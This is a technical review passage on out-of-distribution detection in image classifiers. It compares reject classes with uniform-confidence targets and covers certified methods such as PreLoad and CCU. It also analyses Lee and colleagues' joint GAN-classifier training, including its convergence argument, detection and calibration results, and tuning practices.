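Vernekar and colleagues recommend replacing the uniform target with a reject class. In each outer region of a ReLU network, one class's logit almost always grows fastest, so the network becomes confident in that class. A uniform target prevents this only if the leading slopes are exactly equal, and small training errors break the tie. A reject class works if its own slope is the highest, which small errors usually don't change. The classifier would then grow more confident that inputs are outliers as they get farther from the data.

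Vernekar and colleagues tested a classifier with a reject class on two clouds of points in a box. After training on outliers close to the clouds, it labelled distant test points correctly. When the training outliers filled the whole box, neither the reject class nor the low-confidence target was clearly better. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the reject class will do better in every outer region, and they expect the result to depend on how completely the outliers surround the data. In a separate test, they found that GAN-generated outliers failed to surround the data.

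Lee and colleagues had already tried a reject class on images and found it worse than the uniform target. They used one minus the probability of the reject class as the confidence score, with these AUROCs:

| Test outliers | Reject class | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (used in training) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 5.2% | 31.8% |
| LSUN | 5.6% | 34.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1% | 14.1% |

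In the paper's text, SVHN is the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 is the source of outliers, but the table lists SVHN as the outliers. The table is probably right, because its figures for the uniform target, including the 80.56% classification accuracy, match those of the CIFAR-10 classifier in the main experiment.

Both targets did worse than chance on every type of outlier absent from training. With a reject class, the detector scored a TinyImageNet photograph as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 test image in about 95% of pairs. Another detector, ODIN, applies temperature scaling and slightly alters each input before scoring it. It raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet to 47.3% for the reject class and 70.6% for the uniform target. The uniform target still did better, but the experiment compares the two in conditions where both generalise badly.

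Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the reject class overfitting to the training outliers. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the generated outliers may not have followed the edge of the data well. This misdescribes the experiment, in which the outliers were real photographs of house numbers. The photographs were not boundary samples either, so the result is little evidence of how a reject class would behave if it were trained on outliers that do surround the data.

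Later comparisons with large, varied sets of real outliers disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject option detected outliers less well than those with ordinary class outputs, even after Outlier Exposure. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite, using 300,000 random images as outliers. Averaged over six test sets, the reject class had an FPR95 of 5.7% on CIFAR-10 and 27.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 11.7% and 60.2% for the uniform target. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal scores for both targets combine the same two quantities: the probability that an input is in-distribution and the class probabilities it would then have. If so, the differences would come from how the networks learn and how researchers compute the score,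 not from the information each target could provide.

Rashid and colleagues also tested the argument about distant inputs directly by multiplying noise images by 10,000. With a uniform target, FPR95 was at least 99.4% on four of the five training datasets, so the detector accepted nearly everything. With a reject class, FPR95 averaged 20% on CIFAR-10 over five runs, with a reported error of 20 percentage points. If that is a standard error, four runs that rejected every distant input and one that accepted them all would give these figures. On SVHN the average was 80%, again with an error of 20 points, which fits four runs that accepted every distant input and one that rejected them all. A reject class can evidently get the highest score far from the data, as Vernekar and colleagues expected, but this may vary between training runs.

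### Classifiers with guarantees far from the data

Rashid and colleagues make the outcome certain by changing how the reject logit depends on the input. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the network's last internal features, $G(x)$. In their method, PreLoad, the reject logit uses the squares of those features with positive weights:

$$z_{K+1}(x) = \langle w_{K+1},\, G(x)^2 \rangle + b_{K+1}, \qquad w_{K+1} > 0$$

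As the features grow, the reject class's logit increases quadratically while the others increase at most linearly, so it eventually becomes the largest. Under a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues, Rashid and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks the reject class has the largest logit in the limit along almost every ray. In their tests on distant inputs, FPR95 was zero on all five datasets.

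The theorem gives no distance at which the reject class takes over. Suppose a single feature has the value g, an ordinary logit is 10g and the reject logit is 0.01g². The ordinary logit is larger until g reaches 1,000, a value that valid images may never produce. PreLoad therefore also trains its reject class on real outliers. Rashid and colleagues note that networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the internal features of each input, cannot become arbitrarily confident because their logits stay bounded. However, bounded logits can still give a confidence of 99.9%, for example when there are two classes and their logits differ by 7.

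Meinke and Hein return to the uniform target and provide a distance. Their classifier, called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), mixes the network's prediction with a uniform one in the same way as the ideal solution of the confidence loss, with weights w(x) and 1 − w(x). A network trained with the confidence loss must learn w(x) implicitly and extrapolate it, whereas CCU computes it from two explicit density models, one for training data and one for outliers:

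$$w(x) = \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(x)}{\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, \hat{p}_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Each model is a mixture of Gaussians, and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to training inputs. Meinke and Hein make every Gaussian in the outlier model wider than every one in the data model. Far from the data, the data model's density therefore falls much faster than the outlier model's, so w(x) tends to zero and the predicted probability of each class tends to 1/K, whatever the network outputs.

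Suppose the data and outlier models are one-dimensional Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and λ is 1. Even if a two-class network is 100% confident everywhere, the combined confidence is 83% at the centre, 65% at a distance of 2 and 50.01% at a distance of 5. The general theorem gives the distance from the training data beyond which every class probability is at most $(1+\epsilon)/K$, for any chosen ε. A second result limits confidence throughout a region around a given point, and Meinke and Hein used it to choose the regions for their noise test. No search succeeded against CCU on any of the five datasets.

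With the guarantee, CCU performed only slightly worse on ordinary tests. On CIFAR-10, its classification error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% after ordinary training, and its AUROC against LSUN classrooms was 98.2%, compared with 98.6% for Outlier Exposure. But CCU was trained with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, so these results don't show that a few generated boundary samples would be enough. Meinke and Hein did not use a GAN as the density model because there is no direct way to control its likelihood far from the training data.

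*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) uses a binary discriminator, a network that only separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the resulting joint classifier becomes less confident away from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes overconfidence mainly to using a single estimate of the weights and ignoring uncertainty about them. Averaging predictions over plausible weights reduces overconfidence because predictions far from the data vary more as the weights change. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) argues that such networks can still be overconfident far from the data, though less so than ordinary ones, and proposes a further change to the model.

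Newer methods still train classifiers to make uniform predictions on generated samples. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) fills half of each training batch with inputs generated near boundaries derived from optimal transport, a theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. It measures average confidence on test outliers. Training for uniform predictions on these samples does not by itself guarantee equal slopes, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies if the classifier is a ReLU network with unbounded inputs.

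For image classifiers, a guarantee about very distant inputs may matter less than performance on realistic ones. Rashid and colleagues also tested a detector that fits a mixture of Gaussians to a network's internal features. Both this detector and PreLoad rejected every distant input, but on realistic outliers for CIFAR-10, the detector's FPR95 was 38.0% and PreLoad's was 6.0%.

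## How the generator and the classifier are trained together

Lee and colleagues train three networks at once: a classifier with weights θ, a generator G that supplies the outliers, and a discriminator D that compares generated inputs with training data. A single formula, the joint confidence loss, covers all three:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{classification}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_G}\bigl[\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\bigr]}_{\text{uniformity penalty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]}_{\text{GAN loss}}$$

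The first two terms are the confidence loss, with outliers drawn from the generator's distribution $P_G$. The rest is the original GAN objective. The classifier affects only the confidence loss, and the discriminator affects only the GAN loss. The generator affects both the uniformity penalty and the GAN loss, because both contain averages over its samples.

The generator and the classifier cooperate on the uniformity penalty, since both are trained to lower it. The classifier lowers it by becoming less sure about the samples it receives, and the generator lowers it by producing samples the classifier is already unsure about. In ACET, the method of Hein and colleagues, the search for outliers works against the classifier instead, because it looks for the inputs on which the classifier is most confident.

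For the classifier, the penalty weight β sets how much uniform predictions matter relative to correct labels. For the generator, it sets how much low classifier confidence matters relative to resemblance to the training data. Raising β to make the classifier less sure about outliers therefore also changes which outliers the generator produces.

### One round of training

The algorithm repeats three updates, each on a small batch of M examples. Lee and colleagues set M to 64 or 128 in their image experiments.

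1. **Discriminator.** The generator turns M random noise vectors into inputs, and the discriminator receives these along with M training inputs. Its weights move up the gradient of the GAN loss, which raises D on training inputs and lowers it on generated ones.
2. **Generator.** With fresh noise vectors, the generator's weights move down the gradient of
$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z_i))\bigr) + \frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{KL}\bigl(U \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid G(z_i))\bigr)$$
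The gradient passes through the discriminator and the classifier to the pixels of each generated image, and from there to the generator's weights. The other two networks do not change during this step.
3. **Classifier.** With more fresh noise and a batch of labelled training inputs, the classifier's weights move down the gradient of the confidence loss.

Suppose β is 1 and the generator could produce any of three images for a ten-class digit classifier. For each image, the classifier splits the remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes. The generator's loss on each image is the sum of the last two columns.

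| Generated image | D | Top class probability | log(1 − D) | Uniformity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing 7 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.51 | 1.76 |
| Malformed digit | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Random noise | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The generator's loss is 1.25 for the convincing 7, −0.24 for the malformed digit and −0.01 for the noise. The malformed digit gives the lowest loss because it looks somewhat like training data but leaves the classifier unsure.

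Lee and colleagues intended the penalty and the GAN loss to balance so that the generator produces samples at the edge of the data. They suppose that the classifier already gives nearly uniform predictions on every outlier. The penalty is then close to zero for any outlier, however far it is from the data, and only discourages samples that look like training data. They expect the GAN loss to be high for samples far from the data, which should draw those samples back.

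The example depends on the discriminator being unsure about the malformed digit. If the training data contained no such digits, a perfect discriminator would give it a D of 0, just like the noise. The loss would then be 0.12 for the digit and 0 for the noise, so the generator would do better to produce noise.

### Classifier confidence as a stand-in for density

To push samples out of dense regions, Lee and colleagues use the classifier in place of the separate density model of Dai and colleagues, on the assumption that

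$$P_{\text{in}}(x) \approx \exp\bigl(\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\bigr)$$

The method uses the classifier's confidence to approximate how dense the training data is around a sample. A confident prediction indicates a dense region and a uniform prediction a sparse one, so lowering the penalty on non-uniform predictions moves generated samples towards low density. "Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples" notes that this approximation is closely related to the inception score, a measure of how realistic generated images look.

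The right-hand side cannot literally be a density, because it is never below 1 and its integral over an unbounded space would be infinite. At best it could rank inputs by density, but ordinary classifier training gives no reason to expect that. A classifier learns the probability of each class given the input, which depends on the ratios between the class densities. If every class density were a thousand times lower at some input, the ratios and the correct prediction would stay the same.

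For example, two equally common classes might be Gaussian clouds in a plane, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). If a classifier predicts the correct probabilities, the gap between its two logits is 20 times the horizontal coordinate. The gap is 200 at the centre of the right-hand cloud and also at (10, 50), which is fifty standard deviations away and has effectively no data around it. At (50, 0), which is also effectively empty, the gap is 1,000, so the approximation would assign that region a higher density than the centre of the cloud.

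Confidence also falls at class boundaries, which can run through ordinary data. Suppose the ten-class classifier splits a probability of 0.9 evenly between 4 and 9 for an ambiguous but normal digit, and the other eight classes share the rest. The penalty is 1.36, compared with 1.76 when a single class has the whole 0.9. The penalty therefore pushes the generator somewhat towards ambiguous digits, even if they are common in the training set.

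The classifier's confidence becomes a better guide to density once the classifier has learned to be unsure outside the data, but the generated samples are supposed to teach it that. Lee and colleagues avoided this circularity when they demonstrated the generator on its own. They first trained the classifier to be unsure on other outliers, using samples from a box around the data for points in a plane and Gaussian noise for MNIST. Then they held the classifier fixed and trained the GAN with β = 1. The joint algorithm has no such pretraining step, so in the early rounds the generator follows the confidence of a classifier that has learned little about either the classes or the outliers.

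### What an ideal generator would do

The following analysis is this report's own. It assumes a perfect discriminator and a generator that can produce any distribution, and at first it holds the classifier fixed. Write $k(x)$ for the uniformity penalty at x. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, a perfect discriminator turns the GAN loss into twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) minus a constant. The generator then minimises

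$$2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{in}} \,\|\, p_G) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_G}[k(x)]$$

over all distributions $p_G$. If the generator puts slightly more probability at x, this quantity changes at the rate

$$\log\frac{p_G(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_G(x)} + \beta k(x)$$

The first part equals $\log(1 - D^*(x))$ for the perfect discriminator $D^*$, so the rate is the loss on a single sample from the example above. At the optimum, it must have the same value everywhere the generator produces samples. Otherwise the generator could lower its loss by moving probability from a costlier place to a cheaper one. Call that common value −λ, where λ is the number that makes the total probability 1. Solving for the ratio of the two densities gives, wherever training data occur,

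$$\frac{p_G(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1}{e^{\lambda + \beta k(x)} - 1}$$

The ratio falls as k rises, so the ideal generator produces fewer copies of the inputs on which the classifier is most confident.

Outside the data, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is zero and the perfect discriminator correctly classifies every generated input. The first part of the rate is then log 1 = 0, which leaves only βk(x). Any samples that the generator places outside the data therefore go where k is smallest, regardless of their distance from the data.

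Suppose a ten-class classifier assigns 0.9 to the correct class on all training data and divides the rest evenly, so k is about 1.76. Suppose also that its prediction is uniform somewhere outside the data, so k is zero there. If the generator copies the data exactly, D* is one half and the generator's loss is −log 2 + 1.76β on every sample. A sample outside the data can have a loss of zero. Copying is therefore best as long as 1.76β is at most log 2 (about 0.69), which means β can be up to about 0.39.

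Above that value, λ is zero and the share of samples on the data is $1/(e^{1.76\beta} - 1)$:

| β | Share of samples on the data | Share outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 | 21% | 79% |
| 2 | 3% | 97% |

The values of the generator's objective, which it minimizes, confirm the result at β = 1. The objective is 1.76 if the generator copies the data, all of it from the penalty. It is 2 log 2, or 1.39, if the generator leaves the data completely, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2. It is 1.20 for the mixture with 21% on the data. The divergence reaches its limit once two distributions do not overlap, which is why moving them farther apart has no effect.

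Assuming that the data has a sharp limit is a simplification. A Gaussian cloud has some density everywhere, so the formula for the ratio also applies everywhere. The ratio is then constant wherever k is zero, and the generator's samples there follow the shape of the data's tail. Most of them would lie close to the data, as Lee and colleagues intended.

However, matching the shape of the tail lowers the generator's objective only very slightly. If β is 1 and the region where the classifier is unsure contains one millionth of the data's probability, the reduction is about 0.000015, compared with a total of 1.20. A training set of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's, would probably contain no image from that region, so a discriminator would have no examples from which to learn the shape.

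### When the classifier responds

In joint training, the classifier also changes. Suppose every training input has one clear label, the discriminator is always perfect, and the generator and the classifier take turns reaching their optimum. The classifier's best prediction then follows from the general result of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Its confidence on the training data is $w + (1 - w)/10$, where $w = 1/(1 + \beta r)$ and r is the share of generated samples that lie on the data. The table starts from a confidence of 0.9 and assumes that in every round the classifier gives a uniform prediction somewhere outside the data.

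| Round | β = 1: samples on the data | β = 1: resulting confidence | β = 2: samples on the data | β = 2: resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.84 | 3.1% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.77 | 0.9% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.57 | below 0.01% | above 0.999 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.55 | below 0.01% | above 0.999 |

At β = 1, generated samples that fall on the training data lower the classifier's confidence there. Lower confidence reduces the penalty for copying the data, so the generator copies more of it in the next round. By the fifth round, the generator reproduces the training distribution exactly, and the uniformity penalty amounts to label smoothing. Neither network can then improve unless the other also changes. A classifier that starts with a confidence of 0.99 takes longer to reach the same point.

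At β = 2, the opposite happens. Few generated samples lie on the data, so the classifier becomes more confident there. This pushes the remaining samples to regions where the classifier already gives a uniform prediction. The penalty's gradient is zero on these samples, so the classifier learns nothing new from them.

At β = 2, the outcome depends on the starting point. Training would not change a generator that already copies the data if it is paired with the best classifier for that situation. Copying the data is stable in this sense for every β that Lee and colleagues tried. None of these ideal outcomes gives the classifier useful samples at the edge of the data. If real training produces such samples, they must end up close to the data because of the limits of real networks and the course of training.

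### What could keep real samples close

One candidate is the discriminator's imperfection. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) stresses that GAN training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence only in the idealised case of an optimal discriminator. Real discriminators have a limited number of weights, and, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains, developers train them on finite sets of real and generated samples. The output of such a network usually changes gradually between the two sets. A malformed digit may therefore get a higher D than noise, even if neither occurs in the training data, and the generator can follow the slope between them towards the data.

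A discriminator that separates the two sets completely gives the generator no slope to follow. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) explains that the optimal discriminator in this case outputs 1 on all real data and 0 on all generated samples, and notes that a constant output causes problems in practice. To keep generated samples close to the data, the discriminator must therefore be good enough to recognise distant samples but not so good that it treats every sample outside the data alike.

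The form of the generator's loss also matters. In Lee and colleagues' algorithm, the generator minimises log(1 − D). The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit from which the discriminator computes D has size D. This is 0.3 for the malformed digit in the earlier example but only 0.01 for the noise, so the pull towards the data is weakest for the samples that least resemble the data. The gradient of the uniformity penalty does not shrink in this way.

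Goodfellow and colleagues had recognised this problem in the original GAN, where the discriminator easily rejects poor samples early in training and the generator gets too little gradient to learn from. They proposed maximising log D instead, for which the gradient has size 1 − D, or 0.99 on the noise. With this change and β = 1, the losses in the example would be about 2.7 for the convincing 7, 1.3 for the malformed digit and 4.6 for the noise. The noise would then have by far the highest loss, whereas before it had the second-lowest loss, close to the lowest.

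Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their substitute generator loss leads to the same fixed point as the original, but that applies to a GAN on its own. When the uniformity penalty also acts on the generator, the two losses pull it towards the data with different strengths, so it can converge to different solutions even with the same β. A replication that makes this common substitution may therefore train a noticeably different generator.

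Where the samples lie could also depend on when training stops. A generator's first outputs are usually unlike any training image, and as they improve, they may pass through the edge of the data.

### Covering the whole edge

Even if the samples stay close to the data, they may all lie on one side of it. Vernekar and colleagues point out that the generator can achieve a low loss without covering the whole edge. In the ideal case, all points outside the data where k is zero are equally good for the generator, so it could put all of its outlying samples at one of them without raising its loss. The classifier would then learn little about the other points outside the data.

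Lee and colleagues considered a remedy in an appendix. Because outliers usually occupy a much larger space than the training data, they argue, the distribution of outliers should have higher entropy, meaning that it should be more spread out. A GAN doesn't compute the density of its own samples, so they could not maximise the entropy directly. They used the pull-away term instead, which Dai and colleagues had also used to increase variety:

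$$\text{PT} = \underset{i \neq j}{\text{average}}\; \cos^2 \varphi_{ij}$$

Here $\varphi_{ij}$ is the angle between the i-th and j-th generated samples in a batch, treated as vectors of pixel values. The squared cosine is 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. Minimising its average over all pairs makes the samples point in different directions.

This term rewards variety but doesn't keep samples near the data. Doubling every value in a sample leaves all the cosines unchanged, so the term doesn't depend on how far a sample lies from the origin. Lee and colleagues found that it often improved detection, but they left it optional because it made training more complex and the gains were small and inconsistent.

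### Does the alternation converge?

Lee and colleagues call their procedure alternating minimisation and write that it is guaranteed to converge because it "monotonically decreases the objective function". This argument is valid if every step lowers the same quantity and that quantity has a lower limit. The quantity must then converge, although the weights might still drift or end up at a poor solution.

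The joint algorithm doesn't meet the first condition, because the discriminator's update raises the objective. Suppose D is one half everywhere, which gives a GAN loss of −log 4, or about −1.39. If the generated samples are easy to recognise, training the discriminator raises this loss towards zero. The generator's next update may lower it again, but the objective isn't guaranteed to be lower after each round. The updates also use small random batches, so even a step meant to lower the full objective can raise it.

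A game with two numbers shows that alternating updates can go on forever. One player chooses x to minimise the product xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The only point at which neither gradient calls for a change is (0, 0). In each round, y increases by the current value of x, and then x decreases by the new value of y. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the pair goes through

$$(1, 0) \to (0, 1) \to (-1, 1) \to (-1, 0) \to (0, -1) \to (1, -1) \to (1, 0)$$

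and returns to its starting point after six rounds. Smaller steps give a slower cycle around (0, 0) but still don't reach it. The joint algorithm is far more complicated and may behave better than this game, but it has the same alternation between ascent and descent, so its convergence needs a different argument.

Goodfellow and colleagues give a convergence proof for the original GAN. They assume that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and that each update makes a small improvement to the distribution $p_G$ itself rather than to a network's weights. The generator's objective is then convex in $p_G$, so it has no poor local minima, and $p_G$ converges to the data distribution. They acknowledge that real generators, which are trained by adjusting a network's weights, lack this guarantee.

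The same proof would cover Lee and colleagues' generator if the classifier were fixed, because the uniformity penalty is linear in $p_G$ and leaves the objective convex. But the generator would then converge to the ideal solution derived above, which has no particular tendency to stay at the edge of the data. The proof also doesn't extend to a classifier that changes every round, because each change gives the generator a new objective.

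The assumption that the discriminator is optimal also fails in practice. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) shows that when the discriminator is short of its optimum, the generator minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A generator update can lower this bound by making the discriminator's estimate less accurate instead of bringing the real and generated distributions closer.

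The printed algorithm repeats its updates "until convergence", but in the image experiments Lee and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data.

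## Detection and calibration results of joint training

Lee and colleagues presented joint training in 2018 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, with experiments on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They used the same 13-layer VGGNet classifier as in their tests with real outliers. The generator and discriminator followed DCGAN, an early GAN design built from convolutional layers. One classifier learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from 50,000 images, and another learned the ten digits of SVHN from 73,257. The penalty used only outliers from the generator. Lee and colleagues tested each classifier on the other's dataset and on photographs from TinyImageNet and LSUN, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

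### Detection of unfamiliar images

The table gives results for the maximum softmax score, first after ordinary training and then after joint training. Detection accuracy is the share of inputs that the best threshold sorts correctly when half are in-distribution and half are OOD, so guessing gives 50%.

| Training data | Test outliers | TNR95 | AUROC | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% → 90.1% | 62.6% → 97.6% | 78.6% → 93.6% |
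| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% → 99.0% | 64.6% → 99.6% | 79.6% → 97.6% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% → 98.9% | 61.8% → 99.6% | 78.2% → 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% → 25.4% | 46.6% → 66.8% | 66.6% → 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% → 35.0% | 39.6% → 72.0% | 62.6% → 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% → 39.1% | 40.7% → 75.1% | 63.2% → 77.8% |

Joint training improved every figure, but the SVHN classifier ended up much better at rejecting unfamiliar images than the CIFAR-10 classifier. With a threshold that accepts 950 of 1,000 familiar images, the SVHN detector would accept 11 of 1,000 LSUN scene photographs after joint training, compared with 537 after ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 detector would still accept 609, compared with 860.

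Classification accuracy hardly changed. It rose from 80.14% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and went from 93.82% to 93.81% on SVHN.

For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using generated outliers in training made LSUN images much easier to detect than using real house numbers from SVHN, which gave a TNR95 of only 10.5%. For classifiers trained on SVHN, real CIFAR-10 photographs worked slightly better than generated outliers, with a TNR95 of 100% on LSUN. The GAN therefore helped most when the available real outliers were a poor choice.

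The gain was smallest for the CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers, where TNR95 rose by 11.7 points. Adding the optional pull-away term brought TNR95 back down to 13.2%.

Lee and colleagues also compared joint training with the ODIN detector. The plain softmax score of a jointly trained classifier usually did better than ODIN on an ordinary classifier, and combining ODIN with joint training improved detection further. A better detection score on the ordinary classifier therefore could not easily have provided the same benefit as joint training.

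Gradient maps, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the predicted class, showed a similar pattern. After ordinary training, the maps were sharp for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but training with the confidence loss left them sharp only for familiar ones. For the SVHN classifier, the gradients on unfamiliar images were almost zero. This is expected if predictions on these images are nearly uniform and small changes to the input do not affect them, but the maps cover only a few example images.

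### The control with an ordinary GAN

To test whether the new generator objective mattered, Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers with samples from an ordinary GAN. They first trained this GAN to imitate the training data, then applied the same uniformity penalty to its samples. Classification accuracy was again close to that of ordinary training, at 80.27% on CIFAR-10 and 94.08% on SVHN.

A perfect ordinary GAN would generate images like the training data rather than outliers, so the penalty would amount to label smoothing. In practice, the ordinary GAN often improved detection, though not always, and joint training beat it in every comparison. The ordinary GAN's detection results appear only in a bar chart without numbers, so it is hard to tell what share of the total gain an ordinary GAN can provide.

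Lee and colleagues attribute the control's success to the imperfections of real GANs, which may accidentally produce a few samples at the edge of the data. That is plausible, since a small GAN trained on CIFAR-10 will produce many malformed objects. But the penalty might also help by reducing the classifier's confidence in general. Lee and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained with label smoothing and no generated images, which would help separate the two explanations because it would have only the second benefit.

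The further gain from joint training also can't be attributed to boundary placement alone, because joint training gives the classifier more varied samples. The ordinary GAN had finished training before the classifier started, so its samples came from one fixed distribution. In joint training, the generator starts untrained and changes throughout, so the classifier sees crude images early on and more realistic ones later. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that varied outliers work better than narrow ones, so this variety could account for part of the gain wherever the final samples lie.

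A closer control would train an ordinary GAN alongside the classifier and remove the uniformity penalty only from the generator's update. The classifier would still train on samples that change as the generator learns, with the same penalty applied to them. Any remaining difference from joint training would then come from the generator's objective, including its indirect effects on the discriminator and classifier.

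### Calibration on familiar images

Joint training also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on in-distribution test images. Lee and colleagues sorted predictions into 20 bins and measured the error with and without temperature scaling.

| Training method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.45% | 5.30% |
| Joint | 14.62% | 5.13% |
| Ordinary, with temperature scaling | 7.07% | 2.80% |
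| Joint, with temperature scaling | 6.19% | 1.39% |

On CIFAR-10, joint training lowered the calibration error by 3.83 percentage points, whereas temperature scaling of the ordinary classifier lowered it by 11.38. When both classifiers were temperature-scaled, the advantage of joint training shrank to 0.88 points. Someone who only wanted calibrated confidence on familiar images would therefore get most of the benefit from temperature scaling, without training a GAN. On SVHN, the advantage of joint training instead grew from 0.17 points before temperature scaling to 1.41 after it. The table has no measure of variation between training runs, so such small differences are hard to interpret.

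By a rough estimate, most of the ECE improvement on CIFAR-10 came from lower confidence rather than higher accuracy. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The ordinary classifier's average confidence would then be 98.59% (80.14% accuracy plus 18.45% ECE), and the jointly trained classifier's would be 96.01% (81.39% plus 14.62%). Lower confidence would account for 2.58 points of the 3.83-point improvement, and higher accuracy for the other 1.25.

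Label smoothing could easily produce a drop of that size. According to the formula of Bitterwolf and colleagues, generated samples that coincide with training data lower the ideal confidence there by an amount that depends on βr, where r is the share of generated samples that do so. A drop from 98.59% to 96.01% requires a βr of only 0.03, so 3% of the generated samples would need to follow the training distribution at β = 1, or 30% at β = 0.1. This assumes that those samples cover the training data evenly and that the classifier reaches its ideal predictions.

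Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, object that entropy penalties and temperature smoothing improve calibration by lowering confidence, even for many predictions that deserve high confidence. A uniformity penalty on generated images that look like training data has much the same effect.

Smoothing alone could also explain the better calibration, so it is weak evidence that the generator found the edge of the data. The better detection is harder to explain this way, because smoothing sets no target for unfamiliar inputs. Some generated samples probably fell outside the data and helped the classifier learn about outliers, but we can't tell from the detection scores how close those samples were to the edge.

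### Tuning on the test outliers

Lee and colleagues chose from 21 penalty weights, two batch sizes and three learning rates, which allows 126 combinations. They selected the combination with the lowest detection error on validation data that included 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. The generator needed no real outliers, but they tuned the method on the same kinds of images they used to test the detector. They don't say whether they excluded the validation images from the test.

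*Generalized ODIN* (2020), which adapts ODIN to need no OOD data for tuning, objects to this practice in general because outliers are hard to define in advance and the choice of them can easily bias what a method learns. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained on real outliers, but took them from a dataset entirely separate from those used in the test.

A single trained network seems to have been used for all test sets, since each classifier has only one published accuracy figure. The range of penalty weights included zero, which trains the classifier in the ordinary way. If a setting had been chosen separately for each kind of outlier, the method could have fallen back on ordinary training whenever the penalty did harm, and it would seldom have looked worse than the baseline. But in the earlier experiment with real house numbers as outliers, the same tuning procedure produced a classifier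 that was worse than the baseline on LSUN.

Lee and colleagues do not report the weights they selected for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments in which they measured detection. These values would be useful to know because the weight affects where the generator places its samples.

They also say that they report the best test result for each method, which makes the figures higher than a typical run would achieve. The size of this increase depends on the number of runs and how much they vary. If TNR95 had a standard deviation of five points between runs, the best of five runs would average about six points above the mean. The baseline benefits from the same rule, but a method with more variation benefits more, and joint training adds the randomness of a GAN to that of the classifier.

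Selection of this kind could explain much of the 11.7-point gain on house numbers. It is much less likely to explain the 25-point gain on LSUN, and it could not explain the SVHN classifier's gains of more than 40 points unless the runs varied enormously.

### A weak baseline and a puzzling AUROC

A CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of about 80% makes outliers harder to detect than a more accurate classifier would. Classifiers tend to be less confident on images they misclassify, so these images often get low scores. If 20% of familiar images are misclassified, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images must accept at least three quarters of the misclassified ones, along with any outliers that have similar scores. If the classifier were 95% accurate, the detector could reject every misclassified image and still accept 95% of familiar images.

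Better networks trained without any outliers can outperform the jointly trained VGGNet. The more accurate network of Bitterwolf and colleagues had a TNR95 of 47.3% on LSUN after ordinary training, compared with 39.1% for the VGGNet after joint training. The documentation of *odin pytorch*, the code for ODIN, gives an FPR95 of 34.8% for the plain softmax score of a DenseNet, a more modern architecture, with CIFAR-10 as training data and TinyImageNet as outliers. This is equivalent to a TNR95 of 65.2%, compared with 35.0% for the jointly trained VGGNet. Although the DenseNet was tested on cropped photographs and the VGGNet on shrunken ones, the gap suggests that a better classifier may improve detection more than a GAN does. These results don't show whether joint training would improve a better classifier further.

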